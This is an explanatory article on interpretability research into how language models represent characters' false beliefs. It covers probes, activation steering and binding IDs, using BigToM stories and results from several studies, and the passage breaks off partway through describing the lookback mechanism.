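# How language models track the beliefs of characters who never speak

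## What does it mean to track the beliefs of a character who never speaks?

In research on language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, belief tracking means keeping track of what each character in a text thinks is true, including when the character is wrong. Many language models can answer questions about what a character believes, and a small body of research has examined their internal workings to find out how.

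*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) includes a story about Noor, a barista whose customer wants a cappuccino made with oat milk. Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, but a coworker who did not hear the order replaces it with almond milk while Noor is busy elsewhere. The story has two versions, identical until the last sentence, in which Noor either sees the swap or does not. Noor never speaks in either version, and the text never says what Noor believes is in the pitcher. Readers can still infer that belief from whether Noor saw the swap.

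Noor is a silent character, which means the text mentions Noor but none of it is written in Noor's voice. Zhu and colleagues follow each version of the story with a bare statement about the pitcher and give each pairing two labels. The protagonist belief is whether the statement is true according to Noor, and the oracle belief is whether it is actually true in the story.

| Version | Statement | True according to Noor | True in the story |
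|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| Noor does not see it | The pitcher contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| Noor does not see it | The pitcher contains oat milk | Yes | No |

When Noor sees the swap, the last two columns agree, so someone who ignored Noor could fill in both. The columns differ only when Noor misses the swap. Noor's column is also harder to fill in. The oracle column requires knowing only what the pitcher holds at the end, while Noor's requires combining the statement with whether Noor was looking. The oat-milk statement, for example, is true for Noor in one version and false in the other.

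### The false-belief task

A false-belief task is a story in which something changes without a character's knowledge, followed by a test of what that character thinks or will do. Psychologists devised it to study children's theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) retells the original task, by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner (1983). A boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes off to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Children are then asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back.

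The abstract of the 1983 paper, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, gives the pass rates for two such sketches. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both, while 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds did. Forgetting explains little of this, because the four- to six-year-olds had forgotten the object's first location in only about a fifth of the cases where they went wrong.

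Two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the task so that children with autism could take it. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child says where Sally will look for it. This Sally-Anne test became the standard version, as Bloom and German (2000) note.

Researchers test false beliefs because a child who pays no attention to Maxi and reports where the chocolate is will be right whenever Maxi is right. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies and found that preschoolers move from below chance to above chance as they get older. The youngest often say, wrongly, that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is.

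Noor's story comes from BigToM, a set of false-belief stories for language models that Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. Each story follows a template in which a protagonist acts on a desire, an event then changes the situation, and the protagonist either perceives the event or does not.

### Inside a language model

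A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, written as p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). Training adjusts the model's weights until it gives high probability to the words people wrote. Chatbots get further training in following instructions, but they still produce text one token at a time. Next-word training supplies no labels for what any character believes. Any pressure to represent beliefs comes from the text, because the next words about Noor in a story often depend on what Noor knows.

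Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each word position. The first layer represents the input and the last represents the output. Studies of belief tracking examine the layers in between, which are much harder to interpret.

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one word position to another. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier one. When the two match well (their dot product is high), the head carries information from the earlier position to the current one. Each layer has many heads working in parallel. At the end of the text, one of them might bring in the fact that Noor did not see the swap.

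The residual stream is the vector at each word position that every layer reads from and adds to. It starts out representing little more than the word itself and gains context through the layers, so the vector at "milk" may come to encode who poured it and into what. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) run their experiments on the residual stream in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, while Zhu and colleagues work with individual attention heads.

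### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact off a network's activations. Zhu and colleagues give the model a story and a statement, record each attention head's activation x at the last token, and fit

ŷ = σ(xW + b)

for each head separately. W is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that ŷ is the estimated probability that the statement is true for Noor (or for the oracle, if the probe learns from those labels). Fitting means choosing W and b to minimise the cross-entropy between ŷ and the correct labels, and the score is the accuracy on examples kept out of the fitting. The classifier is crude on purpose. Since it can only weigh and add, it could not easily combine "which milk" with "did Noor see" on its own, and if it succeeds, the network has presumably done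 most of the combining already.

Steering means adding a chosen direction, often taken from a probe, to a model's activations while it runs, to see whether its answers change. A change is evidence that the direction affects the output. But a hard enough push in almost any direction might disturb the model, so Zhu and colleagues also add random directions for comparison.

An interchange intervention replaces activations from one run with those from a run on a different story. In one experiment by Prakash and colleagues, the original question is about someone who does not appear in the story, so the right answer is "unknown". In the second story, that person is present and has filled a container with beer. They copy activations from the second run into the first, at one layer and one word position at a time. When this changes the answer from "unknown" to "beer", the copied activations contained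 information that the first run lacked. Because the model itself produced these activations while processing ordinary text, this method is less likely than steering to push the network into a state it would never otherwise reach.

### Answering, decoding and using

These tools make it easy to confuse three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that a model answers correctly, that a probe can decode a character's belief from the model's activations, and that the model uses what the probe decodes.

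A model that answers one kind of question about a character's beliefs correctly may still fail on another. Zhu and colleagues list scores on two-option BigToM questions, where guessing would give 50%. Asked what the character believes, GPT-4 got both the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story right 97% of the time. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, scored 95% when the character's belief was true and 33% when it was false. The three-year-olds show the same pattern, because they report what is really there. An early version of Anthropic's Claude was right on 82% of the false-belief questions about what the character thinks, but on only 28% of those about what the character will do.

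Newer models do better, but a high score doesn't show how a model reached its answers. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note that models often perform at or above human level on story-based tests, yet fail after simple changes to those tests. They also cite the argument that a model could solve such tests without any explicit, human-like simulation of mental states. They instead had models play economic games against an opponent and infer the opponent's strategy from its moves. Probing and intervention studies still use stories, but examine the network's internals.

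Probes can sometimes decode a character's belief from a model's activations even when the model answers questions about that belief incorrectly. They recovered the protagonist's belief from some of Mistral's attention heads, although the model usually gave the wrong answer when that belief was false. Successful decoding also does not show that the model uses the information, since activations may contain information that never affects the output. Zhu and colleagues state that their probes alone leave it unclear whether the representations contribute to the model's reasoning. Showing that they do requires changing the activations and checking whether the answers change.

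### Where the question comes from

The interest in characters' beliefs grew out of a wider argument about what language models are. In the essay "Simulators", which Astral Codex Ten dates to September 2022, just before ChatGPT, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that models such as GPT-3 should be called simulators because they fit none of the types of AI that earlier theorists had discussed: agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. On this view, the model is like a law of physics in that it is a rule for how a text continues, and the characters in the text develop according to that rule. A character can have beliefs and aims that the model as a whole does not, and two characters in the same scene can have opposite ones.

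Strictly, the view that language models simulate characters is about generated text. When a model writes a scene token by token, the characters' conduct unfolds step by step, and "simulation" seems a fair word for that. We would need separate evidence to conclude that the network also runs an internal model of each character when it processes a story someone else wrote.

Andreas makes two claims about the inside of the network. The first is that models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, "and other agents mentioned within it". The second is that these representations then influence what the model writes. These claims correspond roughly to decoding and use, respectively.

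A toy experiment illustrates both. Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A believes one set of propositions, type B believes another, and type O believes everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author, and the training data doesn't identify the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten propositions long. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy. Setting the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles made it generate A-type propositions 89% of the time.

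In the encyclopedia, though, the beliefs belong to the authors who write the text. The network has to infer an author's type to predict that author's next proposition, so one would expect to find traces of the type inside anything that imitates the author well. The same holds for a chatbot playing a part. For people whom a text only mentions, Andreas offers sample continuations from GPT-3. In one, Pat is a physicist and predicts that a bowling ball and a leaf will fall at the same rate in a vacuum chamber. In another, Pat has never seen the demonstration and expects the ball to land first. The continuations fit what each Pat knows, but a sample of text cannot show what in the network is responsible.

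Silent characters matter because they rule out one explanation for why a model represents a character's belief. Noor never speaks, so if a probe finds Noor's belief in the activations, the model cannot have put it there while speaking as Noor. The belief might still be there because it helps predict the narrator's next sentence about Noor, or the answer to a question about the pitcher.

If the model does represent the belief and use it, the finding can be read in two ways. On the simulated-perspective reading, the model runs something like Noor's reasoning from the information Noor has. It starts from the filling of the pitcher, leaves out the swap, and reaches the conclusion a person in Noor's position would reach. On the bookkeeping reading, the model records which proposition goes with which character and looks it up. It would hold one entry linking Noor, the pitcher and oat milk, and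 another for what the pitcher really contains, and the question would determine which one it retrieves. Both processes give the answer "oat milk" when Noor has missed the swap. Any observable difference between them will probably be in what else the model can do with Noor's ignorance, such as predicting that Noor would hand the cappuccino to a customer with an almond allergy without a warning.

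## Can a character's false belief be read from a model's activations and changed there?

Some of the earliest work on this question came from neuroscience. Ziv Williams and colleagues recorded single neurons in patients awaiting neurosurgery. They could accurately predict from the neurons together whether another person's belief was true or false, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Single neurons linked to social reasoning identified for first time* (2021). *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models* (Jamali, Williams and Cai, 2023) drew a parallel between single neurons in the human brain and the workings of language models. Zhu and colleagues narrowed the question to particular statements about particular characters, and they both read and changed the activations.

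### One probe for each attention head

Zhu and colleagues used two chat models of about seven billion parameters (adjustable weights), Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. The input was a story and a statement, with no question or instruction. For each attention head, they fitted the probe ŷ = σ(xW + b) twice, once to the protagonist labels and once to the oracle labels. Mistral has 32 layers of 32 heads, so there were 1,024 probes for each set of labels.

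The oracle label was easy to decode from many heads in all but the earliest layers, and the probe on the best head, in layer 14, reached 97.8% accuracy on held-out examples. The protagonist label was much harder to decode. For most heads the probe did no better than guessing, but for a group in the middle layers accuracy passed 80%.

That 80% is slightly inflated because, with a thousand heads to choose from, some will score well on any one split of the data by luck. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the fitting over 100 random splits, the best head averaged 78.3%, and the next nine averaged between 76.5% and 77.4%. All ten are in layer 10. The best head scored 80.7% on stories where the character sees the event and 76.2% on stories where the character misses it. The similarity of these two scores matters because a probe that had only picked up the oracle label would score near 100% on the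 first kind of story and near zero on the second.

They also fitted a joint probe, which sorts each example into one of four classes according to whether the statement is true for the protagonist and whether it is true for the oracle:

ŷ = softmax(xW + b)

W now has one column of weights for each of the four classes, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The best head averaged 79.0% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The column for "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle" later provided the most effective direction for steering.

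### Combining two facts

The gap between the two labels follows from how BigToM builds its stories. Let s be 1 if the statement names the new state of affairs (almond milk) and 0 if it names the old one (oat milk). Let v be 1 if the character sees the change and 0 if not. The change always happens in these stories, so the oracle label is simply s. The protagonist label is 1 when s and v are equal and 0 when they differ:

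y = sv + (1 − s)(1 − v)

Neither fact helps on its own, and no weighted sum of the two can separate the true cases from the false ones. Suppose a probe gives s the weight a, gives v the weight c, and adds a constant b, answering "true" when the total is positive. The two cases that are true for Noor require a + c + b > 0 and b > 0, which add up to a + c + 2b > 0. The two false cases require a + b < 0 and c + b < 0, which add up to a + c + 2b < 0. These requirements contradict each other, so the probe can get at most three of the four cases right. Logistic regression would normally do worse, because if the four cases are equally common, cross-entropy is lowest when both weights are zero, which amounts to guessing.

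The 78% accuracy is therefore more interesting than it sounds. If a head encoded the two facts separately, a linear probe should stay near chance, as it did for most heads. The heads in layer 10 presumably encode something closer to the combination. Zhu and colleagues tested their top ten heads against a baseline of 75%, the same as the ceiling just derived. All ten beat it by only a few points, but the results held after a strict correction for multiple tests. A non-linear probe with a hidden layer of 256 units got higher accuracies overall, but this is weaker evidence about the network because such a probe can combine the two facts itself.

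This combination may not be a belief, however. BigToM's percept sentence, which says whether the character notices the event, typically contains "not" in only one of its two versions. A probe could therefore recover Noor's label from a head that registered only whether the state was old or new and whether the sentence was negated, without the head representing Noor's point of view.

Two results count against the crudest form of this explanation. In BigToM's Backward Belief task, the story doesn't say whether Noor saw the swap. It says whether Noor then uses the milk in the pitcher or goes back to the fridge for oat milk, and the reader has to infer Noor's belief from that action. The heads that did well on the original task also tended to do well on this one, and their probe directions were very similar across the two tasks. The second result comes from ToMi, an older set of stories in which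 characters miss events by leaving the room. In one story, Evelyn leaves the cellar, and Owen then moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope. Head accuracies on ToMi and BigToM correlated at 0.86, although the directions matched less closely than they did within BigToM.

So the heads respond to more than the words "does not see". A two-fact rule could still explain the results, because leaving the cellar in ToMi plays the same role as not seeing in BigToM. To distinguish the rule from a belief, we would need stories in which a character's belief depends on more than whether she saw one event. Noor might miss the swap and then hear about it from a customer, or see the almond milk go in and miss a second swap back to oat. A model that tracks Noor's information would get both right, while "saw or did not see" would give the wrong answer to the first and no clear answer to the second. BigToM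 doesn't include such stories, because its template has only one event and one chance to notice it.

One could reply that the rule is already a modest kind of perspective-taking, since getting from what Noor saw to what Noor thinks is all that the task asks for. This seems fair as far as BigToM goes. It does mean that a probe score on BigToM alone can't favour the simulated-perspective reading over bookkeeping, because both require the same two facts. (What a state must do to count as a belief is a further question, for a later section.)

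Zhu and colleagues also tested which words in the story the joint direction depended on by measuring how strongly small changes to each input token would affect it. The character's desire and first action, the event, and the sentence about perception stood out, and these are the parts a reader needs to work out the character's belief. A probe at the last token can't show where or in what order the model combined them, so establishing that requires interventions at earlier words.

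### Is the oracle label the model's own belief?

The "self" in the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper refers to the oracle label, which they treat as the model's own belief, formed from everything the story reveals. There is reason to doubt this, because the oracle label is just s, and a probe can recover it by telling statements about the new state from statements about the old one. In BigToM, an event introduces the new state later in the text than the old one, so a fairly shallow cue about word order or change might be enough.

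*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports the same label in a far smaller model, Pythia-70M, which has six layers and about a hundredth of Mistral's parameters. Probes on it still reached 95% accuracy. But when asked the belief questions directly, the model answered 41% correctly in each version, below the 50% expected from guessing. The probes' accuracy therefore seems a poor reason to credit the model with an opinion about Noor's pitcher.

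BigToM also has control stories in which the event changes nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the drink. An oracle probe that reads truth in the story should reject almond milk there, but one that reads the state the event would have produced might not. Even a perfect result would show only that the model follows the plot. It would be strange for the model itself to believe a made-up story, so "what the narrator has established" seems a safer description of the label.

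Related trouble had already come up in work on finding what a model knows. Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed contrast-consistent search, a way of training a probe for truth without any labels. It starts from pairs of texts that differ only in the answer, such as a film review followed by "It is positive" and the same review followed by "It is negative". The probe assigns the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

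(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one, and the second penalises probabilities close to one half. The hope was that few features inside a model other than knowledge would behave so consistently.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the question satisfies this formula perfectly. For any property h with value 0 or 1, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero. The property the probe learns depends on what is most prominent in the activations. To test this, they added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. Many of the resulting probes sorted film reviews by the added word instead of by sentiment.

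In the next experiment, each prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave a film review and Alice's opinion of whether it was positive or negative, which was chosen at random. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's actual sentiment. The activations still encoded that sentiment, because when they were plotted, the main split followed Alice's opinion and a smaller split within each half followed the review. An instruction-tuned model gave an equally clear result only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

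Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading this as the discovery of a character's belief. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" once in Alice's opinion and once in the final answer. A feature that only encodes whether the two words match would produce identical results without representing Alice. A similar worry applies to Noor, where agreement between two parts of the text can also stand in for a point of view.

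Another of their experiments avoids the repeated word. Alice, who dislikes capitalism, answers a series of questions about the topic of a text, wrongly when the topic is a company and correctly otherwise. The probe is then applied to a new example that Alice has not yet answered. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answer on companies. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct answer. But Alice is the person answering in these prompts, so the model may represent Alice's answer because it is about to write it. That explanation would not apply to Noor's belief. In the film-review prompts, someone else speaks last, but the text states Alice's opinion outright.

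The studies of Noor, which came later, avoid the problem of not knowing whose opinion a probe has found by supplying labels for a named point of view. This works for a character because the story settles what Noor thinks. It is less clear what the labels should be for the model itself. Farquhar and colleagues point out that nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows. The oracle labels come from people reading the story, so they reflect what people think the model knows.

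### Steering Mistral and DeepSeek

To find out whether the models use what the probes decode, Zhu and colleagues pushed selected heads along chosen directions while the models answered two-option questions about the stories. If x_l is the residual stream at layer l, the steered version of the next layer's input is

x_{l+1} = x_l + Σ_h Q_h (Att_h(P_h x_l) + α σ_h θ_h)

P_h maps the stream into the smaller space in which head h works, Att_h brings in information from other tokens, and Q_h maps the result back. The added term is α σ_h θ_h, where θ_h is the direction, σ_h is how much activations normally vary along it, and α sets the strength of the change. Only the heads with the most accurate probes receive this term, and the best setting on Mistral used 16 heads.

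The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about what the character believes. "Both" means the model answered correctly for both versions of the same story.

| Direction added | Mistral: character sees | Mistral: character misses | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: character sees | DeepSeek: character misses | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
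| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "true for protagonist" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "true for oracle" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "true for protagonist, false for oracle" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering the same heads along random directions barely changed Mistral's performance, so its gains don't come from just any disturbance to those heads. More surprisingly, steering along the protagonist direction didn't improve Mistral's performance either. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a strong oracle signal masks its effect. Alternatively, the model may not use this direction when it answers, even though the probe can decode the belief along it.

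The joint direction had a large effect. In Noor's story, it corresponds to the oat-milk statement when Noor has missed the swap. One explanation is that it favours whatever was true before the event, which is the right answer when the character misses the event and the wrong one otherwise. This would raise false-belief scores and lower true-belief scores, as happened in both models.

The "both" column helps here because the correct answer differs between the two versions of a story, so a model that gives the same answer twice gets exactly one right. The percentages imply that Mistral got exactly one right in 66% of stories before steering and 35% after, though a few of these may include answers the grader couldn't parse, which count as wrong. On DeepSeek the share rose from 46% to 61%. The share of stories DeepSeek got wrong in both versions fell from 17% to 1%, but nearly all of those stories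 moved to one right answer rather than two. DeepSeek's one-sided answers leaned heavily towards what was really there before steering, and towards the old state afterwards. That looks more like a shifted bias than better tracking of the character. A random direction left DeepSeek with a slightly higher "both" score than the joint direction did.

Mistral's improvement is harder to dismiss. The oracle label is s, so pushing away from it only pushes the model towards the old state. Mistral lost about as many correct true-belief answers with this push as with the joint direction, but its false-belief score rose only to 49%, compared with 66%. So something in the joint direction seems to concern the character. Part of the gain may still come from correcting a bias. A model might be less inclined to say "almond milk" when Noor has missed the swap but still say it, and a push towards "oat milk"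 would then reveal a difference that was already there.

Of the first eight false-belief answers that Zhu and colleagues list as corrected by steering, three had described the belief correctly before steering but given the wrong letter. For instance, when asked about a projector that had lost power unnoticed, unsteered Mistral chose the letter for "turned off" and then wrote that Cheng believed it was ready to use. The grader marked this as wrong. So Mistral's baseline of 33% probably understates how well it could work out characters' beliefs, and some of the gain from steering comes from choosing the matching letter.

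They then applied the joint direction from this task to other tasks. On Forward Action, which asks what the character will do, Mistral's "both" score rose from 26% to 33%, while random directions left it at 26%. On Backward Belief it rose from 16% to 22%, though true-belief accuracy fell from 91% to 73%. DeepSeek's score rose from 31% to 37% on Forward Action but slipped from 29% to 28% on Backward Belief, where random directions reached 32%. On ToMi, Mistral's false-belief accuracy rose from 63.8% to 71.0%. Scores on general tests of knowledge and grammar hardly changed, so the push did not damage the model broadly. Because the direction carries over to new question types and differently written stories, it is unlikely to be an artefact of one template. However, the gains are small, and the direction would also carry over if it simply made the model prefer the old state.

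### Twelve models and a shuffled answer key

Bortoletto and colleagues studied several questions that Zhu and colleagues had left open, including the effects of model size, training and wording. They probed twelve models. Six were Meta's Llama-2 models, in three sizes, each with and without chat training. The other six were Pythia models, in five sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, plus one instruction-tuned version. Like Zhu and colleagues, they used BigToM, but they trained each probe on the residual stream at a given layer instead of on a single attention head.

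The oracle label could be decoded from almost the first layers in every model. The protagonist label became decodable in the intermediate layers, and accuracy rose with model size, reaching about 80% in Llama-2-13B and about 60% in Pythia-12B. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the gap between the families to training, since Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as much text. They also note that Llama-2 was released after BigToM and that Pythia's public training data don't contain it, so some of the gap might come from Llama-2 having been trained on the stories.

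Fine-tuning raised probe accuracy substantially in smaller models, with gains of up to 29 percentage points from chat training in Llama-2-7B and up to 26 points from instruction tuning in Pythia-6.9B. It made little difference in Llama-2-70B. The Pythia gain should be treated with some caution because the tuned model reached around 60%, roughly level with Pythia-12B, so a 26-point gain would put the untuned model's probes well below chance.

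Some probes scored below 50%, particularly in early layers. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, or learning quirks of the training examples that do not hold in general. Balanced stories could make this worse, because a probe that memorises the almond-milk statement with one label will be wrong about its held-out twin, which has the other. Bortoletto and colleagues saw the same problem when they reran Zhu and colleagues' experiment, and found that the earlier code had reset every score below chance to 50%. The reset does not affect the best heads, but some of the heads that appear to be at chance scored below it.

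A large probe might also succeed by learning the labelling itself instead of finding information that the network has organised. The probes for Llama-2-70B had up to 16,385 adjustable numbers. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on the same inputs but replace the real labels with arbitrary ones. A probe that does well on the arbitrary labels can memorise them, so its success on the real labels is only weak evidence that the network has organised the information. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real labels minus its score on the arbitrary ones.

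When Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the protagonist labels, their probes' accuracy fell to chance. They also reduced the activations to the 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 directions of greatest variation, so that each probe had far fewer numbers to adjust. A small set of directions was generally enough to keep most of the accuracy. They conclude that the probes capture structured representations of belief rather than spurious correlations.

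The conclusion seems too strong. In Hewitt and Liang's design, each word type gets a random label and keeps it throughout, so a probe that memorises word types can succeed on sentences it has never seen. Shuffling labels across whole stories leaves no pattern that carries over to held-out stories, so even a probe that had memorised its training set would score 50% on them. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any shortcuts. A probe that relied on "old or new" and "negated or not" would do well with the real labels and fall to chance with the shuffled ones, just like a probe that detected Noor's belief. A useful control for these shortcuts would keep both cues but change what they imply, for example by using a story in which Noor hears about the swap.

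Their tests of wording are more telling. They changed the prompt in four ways:

- Ten random tokens in front of the statement.
- An extra statement from an unrelated story.
- A note that the statement refers to the end of the story.
- A sentence revealing the character's initial belief, for example that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk.

Only the last of these raised accuracy on the protagonist label. The other three generally lowered it in the Llama-2 models, including the note about time, which was supposed to help. Accuracy on the oracle label stayed high, falling no lower than about 95%, when the prompt contained the unrelated statement.

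Part of the drop may come from the probe's position. In Bortoletto and colleagues' example, the unrelated statement follows the one about Noor, so the last token belongs to a sentence about a water valve. By that point, a reader might reasonably have stopped thinking about Noor's view. But the probe could still read the oracle label after the same interruption, so its position can't explain the whole drop. These models do seem to represent a character's belief more faintly than the state of the world, and in a way that depends more on the exact wording.

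The paper's worked example also wrongly says that missing the swap will leave Noor believing the pitcher contains almond milk. The results suggest this error did not get into the data. If it had, the protagonist label would have depended only on whether the statement names almond milk, and would have been the easier of the two labels to decode.

### Edits that need no probe

Bortoletto and colleagues also steered their models, with a method called contrastive activation addition. It takes pairs of completions to the same story, one that shows the wanted behaviour (c⁺) and one that does not (c⁻), and averages the difference in the residual stream at layer l:

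v_l = (1/|D|) Σ [a_l(p, c⁺) − a_l(p, c⁻)]

Here p is the story, a_l is the activation, and |D| is the number of pairs. While the model answers, the method adds a multiple of v_l at every generated token. This takes little compute because Llama-2-70B needs only 80 vectors, one per layer, whereas steering individual heads would first require 5,120 probes.

The best single case is Llama-2-13B-chat. Its accuracy rose from 84% to 97% when the character's belief was true and from 56% to 94% when it was false. It got both versions right in 91% of stories, up from 47%. All three scores come from the same edit, at one layer and strength. Steering heads with probes took the same model only to 59%. A vector from this task also improved results on the others, raising the "both" score on Backward Belief from 31% to 87%. Unlike DeepSeek, Llama-2-13B-chat didn't lose true-belief accuracy as its false-belief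 accuracy rose, so a preference for the old state can't explain the improvement.

Bortoletto and colleagues describe the vector as the direction of taking another agent's perspective. But the completions in each pair differ in whether they answer correctly, so the vector might equally encode something like "give the answer that the text supports". That would explain why true-belief answers improved so much, by 33 points in the untuned Llama-2-13B, although those questions require no perspective other than the narrator's. A simple test would be to build a vector from correct and incorrect answers to ordinary comprehension questions. If it worked as well, there would be little reason to call the original a belief vector.

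The results for the weaker models are less trustworthy. In their appendix, Bortoletto and colleagues list different layers and steering strengths for many of the scores. For Llama-2-7B, the reported 66% on true beliefs comes from layer 11, the 71% on false beliefs from layer 31 and the 54% on both from layer 0, so no single edited model achieved all three. Before any edit, this model and three of the Pythia models scored exactly 44% on all three measures in every task. The three scores can be equal only if a model gets both versions of every story right or both wrong, which would happen if it always picked the same letter regardless of the story. In several cases probe-based steering moved all three scores to 54%, possibly because the model switched to the other letter.

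The preprint also tests the edit on control stories, where the event changes nothing, to check that it does no harm elsewhere. Every model improved. But for all twelve models, the control scores are identical to the ordinary true-belief scores before and after the edit, and the layer and strength are the same too. The same numbers may have been put in two tables. Until this is resolved, the control adds nothing to the true-belief results.

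### The same method on video

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, applied the approach to models that take video as well as text. Their dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 short clips of a grid with three rooms and two coloured triangles that act as agents. In a typical clip, the white agent enters the red room, the yellow agent enters the green room, and the white agent then moves to the purple room. The yellow agent can see this move if it has left its door open, but if it has shut the door, it should still believe the white agent is in the red room.

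Li and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head of two seven-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. Probes on many heads from the middle layers onwards separated correct from incorrect examples, and far more heads allowed this than in Zhu and colleagues' text models. The design may have made this easier, because in closed-door clips the correct examples mask everything beyond the door, which the protagonist can't see, while the incorrect ones show the whole scene. A probe could tell these apart by detecting the mask, without any information about what the protagonist believes.

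Steering along the probes' directions changed the answers. With video and text together, it raised the share of clip pairs where LLaVA-Next-Video got both versions right from 0.8% to 22.0%, still below the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each question. Qwen2-VL rose from 23.6% to 31.2%. But Li and colleagues also report that Qwen2-VL scored 60.4% on open-door clips and 97.4% on closed-door clips after steering. A model with those scores would get both versions right in at least 57.8% of pairs, so the figures must come from different settings or include a mistake.

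Unsteered models often erred in the opposite direction from Mistral. Given video and text, GPT-4o was right about every closed-door clip but only 6.2% of the open-door ones, so it almost always attributed a false belief to the agent, even when the agent could see everything. Li and colleagues suspect that such models rely too heavily on patterns learned from false-belief tasks. If so, GPT-4o's perfect closed-door score is not evidence that it inferred what the agent could see.

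## How does a model work out which character believes what?

Probes at the last word can't show how a model works out a character's belief, so Prakash and colleagues traced the process layer by layer with interchange interventions. On their account, the model numbers the characters, objects and states in a story by order of appearance, and later uses these numbers to find the answer. The idea came from research on how language models link ordinary facts to the right people and things.

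### Keeping facts apart

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed two models, BART and T5, for the state of the things a text describes. One dataset consists of instructions for draining, pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid. The probes recovered the full contents of about 75% of the beakers after the latest instruction, a modest improvement on the 63% expected from assuming that nothing had changed since the start. The probes did better on transcripts of a text adventure game, getting 95% to 97% of entities right, compared with 82% for a probe that didn't use a language model. Editing the representations also changed what the models wrote next in predictable ways.

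In the beaker experiment, the probes read each beaker's contents from the words that first introduced it. This can work in BART and T5 because their encoders take in the whole text at once. The Llama and Qwen models in later studies process text from left to right, so the activations at "Bob" cannot depend on a drink that the story mentions later. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that the word can still hold an address that a later word links to the drink.

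Researchers call this linking "binding". Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it mainly in LLaMA-30B. In a typical text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the question asks which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model adds matching markers, known as binding IDs, to the words that belong together. If e is the person and a the country in pair number k, their activations are

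Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f is the word itself and b is the marker. To find Bob's city, the model looks for the country whose marker goes with Bob's.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the markers from many examples, then used it to swap the markers without changing the words. Before any edit, the model answered at least 99% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 3% or less when they swapped only the markers on the two countries, or only those on the two people. When they swapped both pairs at once, it returned to at least 97%. That recovery is hard to explain if the edits were simply damaging the model, because more damage would not normally restore accuracy.

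In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found that such markers reflect order of mention. Their texts listed seven objects in seven boxes, starting, for example, with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, they found a direction along which the boxes' activations follow the order of the list. When they moved Box Z's activation one step along this direction, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone. Larger steps produced objects further down the list, although some steps repeated or skipped an object. The marker, which they called an ordering ID, records only whether something came first, second, third and so on, regardless of what it is.

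### How a lookback works

Prakash and colleagues found ordering IDs at work in a pattern they call a lookback, which lets the model fetch information from an earlier point in the text. It has four parts:

- The source reference is a marker at some word, such as "first character".
- The address is a copy of that marker at a later word.
- The payload is the information stored next to the address.
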